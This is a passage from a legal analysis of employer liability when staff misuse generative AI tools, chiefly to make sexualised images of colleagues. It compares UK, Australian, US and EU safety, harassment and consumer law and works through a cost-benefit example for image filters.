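The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice.

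The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's safety regulator, bases its approach on this passage. Its guide for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), starts from the presumption that the employer should adopt the measure. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, but HSE may require one whose costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. In two clear-cut examples from the guide, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

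The word "gross" has less legal support than HSE's guide suggests. Elliott and Appleby point out that the judges in *Edwards* did not carry out the computation, because they had too little evidence about the risk or the sacrifice. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), three judges in the House of Lords preferred an older test of whether the precautions are "disproportionate", without the word "grossly". Lord Mance, who was in the majority in *Baker*, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* takes the decision in *Baker* to mean that the disproportion need not be gross, though the two dissenting judges thought otherwise.

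Elliott and Appleby would make the criminal test easier on employers than the civil one, because a crime should require a worse lapse. They suggest that if a civil court values a prevented death at £1.5 million, a criminal court might use about £0.5 million. They rely on the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This argument is not very convincing. Although that rule applies to the exposure to risk, the employer, as they explain, bears the burden of proof on reasonable practicability.

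Under Australia's model law, a court deciding which precautions were required must consider the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm, what the business knew or ought to have known, and which controls were available and suitable. It must assess these before it considers cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". In the UK, an employer planning its precautions would be wise to assume that HSE's version of the test applies, since HSE's inspectors will use it.

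### A worked example

Suppose the firm of 2,000 people estimates that misuse of photographs will cause £30,000 of harm to its staff each year. A supplier offers a control that would prevent 80% of that harm, or £24,000 a year.

If the control costs £20,000 a year, it passes both tests, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. If it costs £60,000, it fails ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it costs £36,000 more than the £24,000 of harm it prevents. The firm might still have to buy it under the gross disproportion test. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, and HSE records a rule of thumb among its nuclear inspectors that starts from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. Under that rule, the firm should be prepared to pay up to £72,000.

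The factor of 3 comes from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, so it is not a reliable rule for photo editors. HSE has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factors. HSE accepts that the ratio can be higher when the risk is greater. The worst result of photo misuse is severe distress or illness for one person or a few people, so an inspector might well accept a ratio below 3.

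HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous industries, deducts the employer's own savings from the cost of a control before comparing it with the reduction in risk. If the £60,000 control saves the firm £15,000 a year in investigations and lawyers' fees, the net cost is £45,000 and the ratio falls to about 1.9. The £30,000 of harm must then exclude those fees, or the firm would count them twice. The firm should also spread one-off costs over the control's life. A £60,000 purchase that lasts five years costs roughly £12,000 a year and easily passes.

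The figures themselves deserve little trust. Nobody has good data on how often staff misuse image generators, and putting a price on a colleague's humiliation is partly a moral judgement. HSE recommends varying the assumptions, especially when an employer uses the analysis to argue against a precaution. The result for the £60,000 control changes a great deal:

| Assumption | Harm prevented each year | Cost as a multiple of harm prevented |
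|---|---|---|
| Original figures | £24,000 | 2.5 |
| Misuse twice as common | £48,000 | 1.25 |
| Misuse half as common | £12,000 | 5 |
| Control prevents 40% of harm, not 80% | £12,000 | 5 |
| Firm first restricts the editor to a few staff, which removes 90% of harm | £2,400 | 25 |

The 80% estimate is probably optimistic. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that users may bypass systems that detect abuse, and that these systems may block harmless material. Blocking harmless material adds to the cost, since staff lose time when the filter rejects a legitimate picture. A determined harasser can also use a free app on a phone, in which case the firm's filter does not protect the colleague. The provider may have test results that would improve the estimate. Safe Work Australia explains that, under the Australian model law, designers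 of AI products must give businesses adequate information about the hazards they have identified.

The calculation is still worth doing, because it makes the firm write down its assumptions and shows which of them matter. But HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving a risk alone, or as a reason to fall below established good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. In most cases, its inspectors compare the employer's measures with good practice. Little good practice has been established for generative AI so far. For a new technology, HSE expects employers to follow existing good practice where it applies, and then ask whether they can do anything more.

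HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice just because some firms have adopted it, and it accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when an employer has done enough. A small or struggling firm cannot claim a lower standard of care. In *R v Howe and Son* (1999), the Court of Appeal reasoned that a lower standard for small companies would leave their employees at greater risk than those of large ones.

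### The hierarchy of controls

The last row of the table shows why the order of precautions matters. An expensive filter looks worthwhile if all 2,000 people have the editor, but not if the firm has already taken the editor away from nearly everyone. Safety law sets the order through the hierarchy of controls, which puts first the measures that depend least on people behaving well. Under the Australian model regulations, a business must eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable. If it can't, it works down the list, combining measures where one is not enough.

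For the photo editor, the list might look like this:

- **Elimination:** switch off photo editing altogether.
- **Substitution:** replace it with a tool that can crop and adjust colours but can't generate new content.
- **Isolation:** give the full editor only to the marketing team, and keep staff portraits out of its reach.
- **Engineering controls:** block sexualised output and uploads of staff portraits.
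- **Administrative controls:** write a rule, train people and set up a way to report misuse.

Personal protective equipment, such as helmets and gloves, comes last among factory precautions and has no obvious counterpart for generative AI. UK regulations contain a similar set of principles, which begin with avoiding risks and end with giving employees appropriate instructions.

Elimination can involve a sacrifice even when the firm spends no money on it. If the marketing team saves hundreds of hours a year with the editor, losing those hours is part of the sacrifice. For the other staff, who might use it twice a year to make a birthday card, the sacrifice is trivial, and the firm would struggle to explain why it gave them the full version.

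The Alabama judges gave Butler Snow and Gordon Rees credit mostly for emails, policies and training, which are all administrative controls. An inspector using the hierarchy of controls would first ask whether the firms could have checked citations automatically or blocked general chatbots for legal research. These technical measures matter most against deliberate misuse, which training does little to stop.

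Australia's model regulations do not apply the hierarchy to psychological risks, although they still require businesses to eliminate those risks or minimise them as far as reasonably practicable. The state of New South Wales extended the hierarchy to psychological risks in 2025. Victoria's 2025 regulations allow an employer to rely on information, instruction and training alone only if nothing better is reasonably practicable. If the employer also uses other measures, training must not be the main one. A Victorian employer therefore could not rely on an annual e-learning module alone to address the risk of AI-generated harassment if better measures were reasonably practicable.

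Controls also go out of date. Safe Work Australia tells businesses to review them before a change that is likely to bring new risks, and gives a software update as an example. This is difficult with AI assistants because providers add features often and sometimes switch them on by default. If an update lets a text-only assistant edit photographs, the firm should assess the risk before staff get it. Better safeguards may also appear. Law firm HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* advises businesses to keep track of AI-based controls that regulators identify in safety alerts. But HSE's inspectors would require a new control only if its cost was not grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

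### What US employers must prove when staff break the rules

The general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers that no specific standard addresses. It requires each employer to keep its workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm to its employees. To prove a breach, the government must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to materially reduce it.

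The clause can cover deliberate wrongdoing. In 2019 the federal commission that reviews safety citations upheld one against Integra Health Management after a client stabbed an employee to death during a home visit. But the requirement of serious physical harm rules out most misuse of generative AI. A humiliating image would rarely meet it, though false instructions for operating a machine might.

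The most useful part of US law here is a defence, "unpreventable employee misconduct". An employer whose worker has broken a safety requirement can escape liability, and in most of the country it must prove four things to do so:

1. It had a work rule designed to prevent the violation.
2. It had communicated the rule adequately to its employees.
3. It had taken steps to discover violations.
4. It had enforced the rule effectively when it discovered them.

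The two law firms would have found it harder to escape if the Alabama judges had applied this test. Both had a rule, but Gordon Rees had no record that Preston had acknowledged its AI policy, so it might have failed to show that it had communicated the rule. Butler Snow was weak on detection, because waiting for people to ask permission does not reveal those who don't ask. Reeves's seniority would also have hurt Butler Snow. He was a partner, and US tribunals tend to treat a supervisor's breach of a rule as evidence that the employer enforces the rule laxly.

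The third and fourth parts are the hardest for an employer with an AI policy to meet. It would need evidence that it was checking how staff used the tool before the incident, and that people who broke the rule faced consequences. A firm with 2,000 users and no recorded violations will have trouble showing that it was checking. Privacy law determines how closely a firm may monitor staff.

### The New South Wales Act on digital work systems

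In February 2026, New South Wales became the first Australian state to write AI into its workplace safety law. NSW Parliament's record of the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* shows that the bill passed on 12 February and received assent on 18 February. The bill defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online ...", which includes a generative assistant. An earlier version also listed "software". Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* explains that the government removed the word because of concerns that the law might cover email and messaging systems.

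NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* makes two changes to the duties of businesses. The first adds an item to the general duty of care in section 19. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that "the use of digital work systems by the business or undertaking" does not endanger its workers' health and safety.

The second is a new section 21A, which concerns the allocation of work by a digital work system. A business must ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that this does not put a worker at risk. It must also consider whether allocating work in this way creates or results in:

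- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

As with other safety duties, the penalties can be large. The maximum fine for a business in the most serious category of offence is A$11,150,183, according to Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*.

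Under the Act, union officials who hold a safety entry permit will also be able to require a business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach. *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, by the state regulator SafeWork NSW, notes that these officials could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow guidelines that SafeWork NSW has to write after public consultation. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770, Mallesons reports, but it need not give access that would break another law. Business groups fear that unions will get into internal emails, payroll and personnel files. The state treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, replied that officials "cannot go on a fishing expedition".

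Most of the New South Wales Act on digital work systems has yet to take effect. SafeWork NSW's undated summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, lists only the provisions on developing the guidelines as in force. The regulator expects the government to start the rest at least a month after the guidelines are published. The law firm Holding Redlich, however, thinks the new duties, unlike the inspection powers, could start before then. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next state election, due in March 2027.

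### Whether the Act reaches misuse by co-workers

Section 21A clearly does not cover an employee who uses an AI assistant to turn a colleague's portrait into a sexualised image, because the assistant has not allocated any work. The section might cover an assistant that allocates tasks so fast that staff can't check its output, which would make careless misuse more likely.

The words "use ... by the business or undertaking" make the new item in section 19 harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, only the employee is using the system when they make a sexualised image for private reasons. On a broad reading, the business uses the assistant by deploying it, and the danger to the colleague comes from deploying it with an unrestricted photo editor and a folder of portraits. When the minister, Sophie Cotsis, introduced the bill, she said the harm comes from how systems "are designed, deployed and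 managed in practice", which gives the broad reading some support.

The Act's history favours the narrow reading. Hamilton Locke traces the Act to a parliamentary committee that in 2022 recommended regulating how software allocates work. NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* presents the aim as making sure that "all work demands must be safe", and its examples are workers whose apps penalised them for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe delivery route. All four risks listed in section 21A are things an employer does to its staff. The Act is mainly about employers' use of AI to manage people, and it gives employers no guidance on deepfakes.

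The uncertainty matters less because the older general duty already covers the problem. Mallesons reports that many commentators thought the new duty unnecessary for this reason, and Mookhey himself described the bill as designed to "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers digital systems. Safe Work Australia's guidance on AI-generated harassment is based on the existing model law. A regulator in New South Wales could already act against a firm that has done nothing about its photo editor, without relying on the 2026 Act.

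The regulator could also act before anyone is harmed. In September 2025 SafeWork NSW issued a prohibition notice that stopped the University of Technology Sydney from announcing job cuts, because it considered that the announcement would put staff at serious risk of psychological harm. A similar notice could in principle stop a firm from giving all its staff an image generator, although the regulator would need good evidence of a serious and immediate risk.

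The union powers may prove to be the most important part of the Act for misuse by co-workers. They apply to any suspected breach of safety law, not just of section 21A. If several women at a firm complained that colleagues were using the assistant to make images of them, a union official who suspected a breach of the general duty could ask the firm to help inspect the assistant. The firm would then have to show someone outside management how it had set up the filters and who had access to the editor. The guidelines will determine how much the official can see.

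Similar rules may spread to other states. An official review of the model law, released in October 2026, recommended a national strategy on AI at work. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's main union federation, lists surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and reduced worker control as the AI risks the strategy should address. The list omits misuse by colleagues, though the review separately calls for stronger protection against harmful behaviour at work. If the model law comes to cover substantially the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act against it.

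## How anti-harassment law judges an employer's preventive steps

Anti-harassment law deals with sexualised images of colleagues more directly than safety law does. In the UK and Australia, an employer is liable for sexual harassment by its staff unless it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. The employer also has a positive duty to take preventive steps before any harassment occurs. US federal law relies mostly on liability after the event.

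### Harassment by staff under the Equality Act

Under the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, unwanted conduct of a sexual nature is sexual harassment if it is meant to violate a worker's dignity or make their surroundings hostile, humiliating or offensive, or if it has that effect. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, gives an example in *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2020) that could easily involve a generative photo editor. A man pastes a female colleague's face onto a pornographic image and sends it to their co-workers, who ridicule her. His conduct counts even though he had no sexual motive, because the image is sexual in nature. Saying it was only a joke, as people who make sexual deepfakes often do, would not excuse him either.

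Under section 109, the employer is liable for harassment that a worker commits "in the course of employment", whether or not it knew. This phrase covers more than the common law test for vicarious liability. In *Jones v Tower Boot* (1997), workers at a shoe factory whipped a 16-year-old colleague of mixed race and burned him with a hot screwdriver. The employer argued that these acts were not part of the workers' jobs. The Court of Appeal told tribunals to give the words their everyday meaning, because otherwise employers could most easily escape liability for the worst harassment. An employee who sexualises a portrait from the firm's intranet and emails it to six co-workers would therefore probably be acting in the course of employment under the Act, though probably not under the common law test.

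Conduct between colleagues can still be too weakly connected with work to count as "in the course of employment". In the EHRC's examples, harassment over drinks in the pub straight after work counts, but a colleague's unexpected late-night visit to a worker's home does not.

### What tribunals accept as reasonable steps

The employer is not liable if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the employee from doing what he did, or anything of that description. In *A statutory defence for discrimination* (2021), the barrister Joseph England says employers rarely use this defence. He analyses one of the few appeal decisions on it, *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021).

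Allay dismissed Mr Gehlen, who is of Indian origin, over his performance after less than a year. Employment Cases Update's *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen UKEAT/0031/20/AT* (2021) explains that he complained of racial harassment only after his dismissal, and that an internal investigation found that a colleague had made racist comments. The colleague had told him, among other things, that he should work in a corner shop. Allay relied on its anti-harassment training as a defence, but the tribunal called the training "stale" and rejected the defence. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that the tribunal was entitled to do so.

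The training was about 20 months old when Gehlen started work, and its slides did not mention race. The company's procedure on bullying and harassment used the word "harassment" only in its title. One colleague heard a racist comment and did not report it, and a manager who knew about the comments did very little. The appeal judges saw this as evidence that the training had not worked on anyone, including the people who were supposed to enforce it.

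A tribunal applies the defence in three stages. It identifies the steps the employer took, considers whether they were reasonable, and then asks whether the employer should reasonably have taken any others. The last stage is the hardest for employers because missing one reasonable step defeats the defence.

A tribunal can consider the cost and likely effect of a further step when deciding whether it was reasonable. The Court of Appeal held in *Croft v Royal Mail* (2003) that an employer need not go to time, trouble and expense for a measure likely to achieve little or nothing. But under *Gehlen*, a step can be reasonable even if it would probably have failed. A step is unlikely to count as reasonable only if it had no realistic prospect of preventing the harassment, and the employer has to prove that it would have been ineffective. Unlike HSE's approach to safety, the *Croft* test does not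 require the cost to be grossly disproportionate before the employer can refuse a step.

Allay weakened its case by sending the harasser for more training after the investigation, which made it hard to argue that more training would have been pointless. A firm that switches off photo editing for most staff a week after an incident would give the claimant a similar argument. It should still switch the editor off, because leaving it on would be worse for its staff and for its defence in the next case.

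An employer can succeed with this defence. In *Campbell v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals* (2025), the appeal tribunal upheld a finding that a hospital trust had done enough to prevent racial harassment. The trust covered acceptable behaviour at induction, displayed its values on posters, assessed staff against them each year and required equality training every three years. The harasser had completed the training shortly before the incident. The trust would have won anyway, because the tribunal also found that he had not acted in the course of employment. In *Gehlen*, the judges had already accepted that the defence might succeed where an employee was "contemptuous" of good training and the employer did not know that he was still harassing people.

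These are all administrative controls, which safety law puts near the bottom of its hierarchy. *Sexual harassment*, advice from Britain's workplace conciliation service, Acas, gives a model example that also uses only administrative controls. A new worker receives the policy, signs up for mandatory training and learns how to report a problem, and the employer has trained senior staff to handle complaints. Acas thinks this employer could probably show that it took all reasonable steps.

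That may be right for an office where harassment is mainly verbal, but it is much less convincing for a firm that has given 2,000 people a tool that can undress a colleague in a photograph. The firm could have blocked that function, and the third stage of the test covers any reasonable step, technical or not. A tribunal shown evidence of a cheap, available filter would have no reason to ignore it just because earlier cases were about posters and slides.

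### The UK's duty to prevent sexual harassment

The *Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023* added a positive duty to the Equality Act. From 26 October 2024, an employer had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of its employees in the course of their employment. The EHRC describes the duty as anticipatory, meaning an employer should think about situations where harassment could happen and act before anyone complains. An employer that has not assessed the risks is unlikely to comply.

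The EHRC illustrates this with a warehouse that updates its policies, trains its staff and consults their representatives, but never considers that customers collecting orders might harass staff, even though one did so six months earlier. The warehouse is in breach despite its other work. By the same reasoning, an employer could assess the risks of office parties and business trips thoroughly and still breach the duty because it never considered that someone might use its image generator to harass staff.

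The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026) confirms that the duty became stricter on 30 October 2026, when "all reasonable steps" replaced "reasonable steps". The UK Government's *Factsheet* explains that the duty now matches the defence, so that employers do not think the duty demands less than the defence does. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that, under the EHRC's revised guidance, an employer that leaves out an available reasonable step will "likely" have failed to comply. The guidance does not require employers to plan for extremely unlikely situations or prevent every incident.

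A lack of complaints is poor evidence that an employer's preventive steps are working. Bhalotra and Ridley (2026), in *Perceptions of Workplace Sexual Harassment and Support for Policy Action*, surveyed 6,000 people in the UK and found that 45% of women had experienced sexual harassment at work at some point in their careers, and that victims rarely reported it. Adom and Oyekanmi, in *UK Harassment Law Is Changing in Three Months*, describe EHRC research that recommends also looking at staff surveys and at data on absence, promotion and retention. The research also suggests at least two ways to report harassment, one of them outside the organisation. An external route would matter a good deal if the person who made the image was the victim's manager, or worked in the IT team that receives reports of AI misuse.

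#### Compensation and enforcement

A worker cannot sue over a breach of the duty alone. But if a tribunal awards compensation for sexual harassment, it must consider whether the employer breached the duty, and it can increase the award by up to 25%. In an example from the EHRC, an employer has policies but trains nobody on them, then fails to investigate a worker's complaint. The tribunal raises her £40,000 award by the full 25%, to £50,000.

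The word "all" makes an increase in compensation more likely. Before 30 October 2026, an employer that had missed one reasonable step could lose the defence but still argue that it had met the weaker duty. Now the same omission also breaches the duty. An employer that tries the defence in a sexual harassment case and fails will have little basis for opposing an increase, though it can still dispute the size.

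The EHRC can act even if no harassment has occurred. It can investigate an employer, require an action plan, ask a court for an injunction or make a legally binding agreement with the employer. Mondaq's *Complaining about sexual harassment amounts to a protected disclosure* mentions such agreements with McDonald's and Lidl, where the EHRC had found evidence of possible breaches of the Act. Few employers are likely to hear from the regulator before an incident, though. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, notes in *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2026) that the EHRC told Parliament it had received no extra money to enforce the stronger duty.

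The duty is also limited to sexual harassment. If an employee used the assistant to make racist caricatures of a colleague, the employer could be liable under section 109, but the duty would not apply. The increase in compensation would not apply either if the case concerned only race.

#### Steps set by regulation

Ministers can now make regulations that specify steps an employer must take to show it has taken all reasonable steps against sexual harassment. The government expects to make them in 2027 or 2028, after a consultation. They may cover risk assessments, published policies, reporting and the handling of complaints. An employer will still have to take every other step that is reasonable in its circumstances.

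Nothing on that list is specific to AI. The EHRC's 2026 draft guidance did refer to AI-generated imagery, but the CIPD could not tell exactly where the reference would go and asked for a full case study on deepfakes. It also noticed that the draft's examples of online harassment involved outsiders, not colleagues using Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. The CIPD wanted the guidance to say what evidence employers should keep, including their reasons for rejecting a step. Keeping such records would be especially sensible for AI controls. For example, a firm that rejects a filter because it blocks too many legitimate pictures should be able to produce the test results.

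#### Harassment by people outside the staff

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* also made employers liable for harassment by third parties, such as customers and contractors, from 30 October 2026. An employer "permits" this harassment if it happens in the course of the victim's employment and the employer failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The liability covers sexual harassment and harassment related to race, disability and other relevant characteristics, and the victim can sue for it directly.

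Britain had a weaker rule from 2008 to 2013, under which an employer had to know of two earlier incidents before it could be liable. The government knows of only two cases brought under that rule. BCLP's *Workplace harassment* (2026) notes that the new law requires neither an earlier incident nor any knowledge on the employer's part. But the government says employers need not "foresee the wholly unforeseeable" or police customers' private conversations.

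For internal AI, the new liability matters if a firm gives accounts to people who are not its employees. An independent consultant who uses the firm's assistant to make a sexualised image of a staff member could be a third party. The definition refers to a "person", so it doesn't cover the assistant. According to Mondaq, an employer would probably not be liable under the Equality Act for abuse that a chatbot produced without human involvement, and safety law may suit that case better.

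### Australia's positive duty

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act 1984 also combines liability with a positive duty. Under section 106, an employer is liable for sexual harassment by an employee in connection with their job, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

A court may examine those steps closely. In *Richardson v Oracle* (2013), the software company Oracle had a code of conduct and required staff to take online training on harassment. The Federal Court still rejected its defence, largely because the material did not tell staff clearly that sexual harassment was against the law. The victim's award of A$18,000 rose to A$130,000 on appeal. An AI policy that bans "inappropriate content" without mentioning images of colleagues might have a similar weakness. Robert Szyba, a US employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that generic policies may give staff too little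 guidance.

The positive duty in section 47C, in force since December 2022, requires an organisation to take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate, as far as possible, conduct including sexual harassment, harassment on the ground of sex, work environments that are hostile on the ground of sex, and victimisation of people who complain. The duty therefore covers demeaning AI images that are not sexual, such as a series of pictures mocking the women in an engineering team. What is reasonable depends on the organisation's size, nature and resources, and on the cost and practicability of the measures.

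The Australian Human Rights Commission has organised its guidelines on the duty into seven standards:

- leadership;
- culture;
- knowledge;
- risk management;
- support;
- reporting and response;
- monitoring, evaluation and transparency.

Most of these steps concern how an organisation treats people, but risk management would also require it to assess the tools it provides. An employer that assessed its photo editor only for data security would miss the risk of someone using it to harass a colleague.

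Since December 2023 the Commission has been able to open an inquiry if it reasonably suspects a breach of section 47C, without waiting for a complaint. It can issue a compliance notice, ask a court to enforce the notice, or accept an undertaking that a court can enforce. Parliament enacted the duty without a fine, and in 2025 the Commission recommended adding civil penalties. An individual cannot sue for a breach.

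The state of Victoria has an older positive duty of its own, which gives some idea of how such an inquiry works. In 2022 the state's equal opportunity commission used it to investigate Bakers Delight, a bakery franchise with many young workers. The commission examined how the company managed the risk of sexual harassment across its shops, rather than deciding whether one person had harassed another.

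### The US defence and its limits

In the United States, the main federal law on workplace harassment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It contains no general duty of prevention that a regulator can enforce before harassment occurs. The employer's liability depends on who the harasser was.

If the harasser was a supervisor, meaning someone with the power to hire, fire, demote or take similar decisions about the victim, the employer is liable by default. Two Supreme Court decisions of 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, created a defence with two parts. The employer must prove both:

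1. It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The victim unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it gave her to prevent or avoid harm, usually by not complaining.

An employer cannot use the defence if the harassment led to a "tangible employment action", such as dismissal, demotion or a significantly worse assignment. Courts also generally refuse it when the harasser is an owner, chief executive or other person so senior that their acts count as the company's own.

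In *Faragher*, a lifeguard sued over harassment by her supervisors. The city had an anti-harassment policy but had never distributed it to its beach staff, and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. The Supreme Court held that the city could not use the defence. An employer that publishes its AI policy on an intranet page that half its staff never open runs a similar risk.

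The second part makes the defence depend on the victim's behaviour as well as the employer's. If a manager makes a sexualised image of a subordinate and she reports it the next morning, the firm cannot plausibly say that she failed to complain. On a literal reading, the firm would be liable even if its precautions were excellent, although some courts have been more lenient when an employer responded promptly to a single incident.

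For harassment by a co-worker, the victim must show that the employer was negligent, usually by showing that it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not act promptly to stop it. Evidence that the employer had no complaints system or did not monitor the workplace is also relevant. But an employer that had a decent complaints system, received no warning and responded well would usually win. Unlike a British employer, it would not have to explain why it had left the photo editor unrestricted.

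The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, has withdrawn its fullest account of what reasonable care involves for employers. It issued this guidance on harassment in April 2024, and recognised in it that sharing computer-generated intimate images without consent could contribute to a hostile work environment. A federal judge in Texas struck out the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity in May 2025, and the agency voted to withdraw the whole document in January 2026. The withdrawal did not change Title VII or the Supreme Court's decisions.

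Some state laws are stricter than federal law. California requires employers to take "all reasonable steps necessary" to prevent discrimination and harassment. A worker can sue over a breach only if actionable discrimination or harassment also occurred, but the state's Civil Rights Department can seek preventive measures without proving that either occurred. California employers also cannot use the *Faragher* defence to avoid liability for harassment by supervisors, though a court may reduce the damages if the victim could reasonably have avoided some of the harm.

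### Cases about fake images

Few workplace cases about deepfakes exist so far, and the one with the largest award probably did not involve AI. In *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), a California appeal court upheld a $4 million award to Lillian Carranza, a police captain. The court described the image as a nude photograph of a woman who resembled her, and it was circulating among officers in 2018, years before today's image generators. Metaverse Law's *Deepfakes* describes it as a deepfake photo of Carranza topless.

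The police department confirmed that staff had shared the image in several places, but refused when Carranza asked it to tell them that the woman was not her and to order them to stop. The court held that knowing her colleagues were passing the image around could be enough to make her workplace hostile, even though she had not seen them do it. The jury could award so much because she sued under state law. Title VII caps damages for distress and punishment at $300,000 even for the largest employers.

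Two lawsuits filed in December 2025 make unproven allegations involving AI images. Bloomberg Government reports that Collin Pearson, a Washington State Patrol trooper with 19 years' service, says agency staff made and widely shared an AI video of him kissing another uniformed trooper. In his complaint, he calls it an attempt to ridicule his sexual orientation. Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, says her station failed to deal with threatening anonymous deepfakes of her, or with scammers who used her likeness to defraud viewers.

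Friedrichs' images came from anonymous senders, so a filter on the station's own software might not have stopped them. Her claim concerns the station's response. In Britain, such harassment might now fall under the rules on third parties if she could show that it happened in the course of her employment. The station would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, which could include providing a way to report fake images and helping to get them removed.

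The Baltimore high school principal whose athletic director faked a racist recording of him also sued school officials for negligence and defamation, and settled. Negligence claims matter for victims whom anti-harassment law does not protect. Jackson Lewis' *From Images to Liability* discusses *Doe v. XYC Corp.* (2005), in which a New Jersey employee had used his work computer to transmit child pornography involving his stepdaughter, who did not work for the company. The court held that an employer that knows of such misuse, and can foresee harm to an identifiable person, may have a duty to take reasonable steps. The court also noted that the company's policy allowed it to monitor its network.

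### The employer's tool and the private phone

Suppose an employee of the firm of 2,000 makes a sexualised image of a colleague of equal rank. The likely results depend more on where he shares the image than on whose software made it:

| What he does | UK and Australia | US (Title VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the firm's editor and emails the image to six colleagues | Firm liable unless it took all reasonable steps | Firm liable if negligent, usually because it knew or should have known and failed to act |
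| Uses an app on his own phone and shows colleagues at work | Same test, but different steps are reasonable | Same test |
| Uses his own phone and shares the image only with friends outside work | Firm probably not liable | Firm probably not liable unless the image affects the workplace |

In the first case, the British firm would probably argue that a determined harasser would have found a free app anyway, but that would not be enough. The EHRC gives the example of an employer that had an anti-harassment policy but did not use induction or training to make sure staff followed it. One of its workers would probably have harassed his gay colleague even if it had, but the employer is still liable because taking those steps would have been reasonable. If the British firm restricted its photo editor, most staff would lose only a minor convenience. It would have to show that the restriction had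 no realistic prospect of preventing the harassment, which is implausible when the tool makes harassment easy for someone acting on a whim.

If he makes the image on his own phone and then shows it around the office, controls on the firm's assistant are irrelevant. The firm should still have a policy that mentions fake images, managers who know what to do about them, and a reporting system that people trust. An employer that had spent its whole budget on filters and neglected these would be in a weak position. Previous complaints about him would also matter, because an employer that knows of earlier harassment may have to take specific steps to stop him repeating it.

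Social media makes the line between private and workplace conduct harder to draw. In *Forbes v LHR Airport* (2019), a Heathrow security officer posted a racist image on her private Facebook page, and a colleague who was her Facebook friend showed it to another colleague. The appeal tribunal upheld a finding that the officer had not posted it in the course of her employment. She was off duty, used her own account and did not mention the airport. The result might be different if an employee posted a fake image in a work team's group chat.

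American judges have been more willing to consider the effect on the workplace. In *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024), a prison psychologist complained about sexually offensive posts on a colleague's personal Instagram account, which many co-workers followed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived her case and rejected the idea that only conduct inside the prison counted. Bloomberg Government's sources list the use of workplace equipment, a manager's involvement and a slow response by the employer among the factors for courts to consider.

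An employer that learns of the image cannot safely ignore it, even if it never reaches the office. The victim may still have to sit next to the person who made it, and the EHRC says an employer should deal with a complaint about a colleague's conduct outside work because failing to do so may itself be discrimination.

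## How consumer law treats misuse that a business could have foreseen

Safety law and anti-harassment law mainly protect people at work and do little for customers. Consumer law protects customers such as a shopper who buys a chair because a marketing assistant edited the scratch out of its photo, or a bank customer whose details an employee pasted into a public chatbot. It has long dealt with businesses whose products and services other people misuse.

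### Products that people misuse

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, allows businesses to supply consumers only with safe products. A safe product presents no more than minimal, acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Manufacturers therefore have to plan for how people will actually use their products. For example, if a product looks like food, they must consider that children may put it in their mouths. A product can fail this test even if it has not injured anyone.

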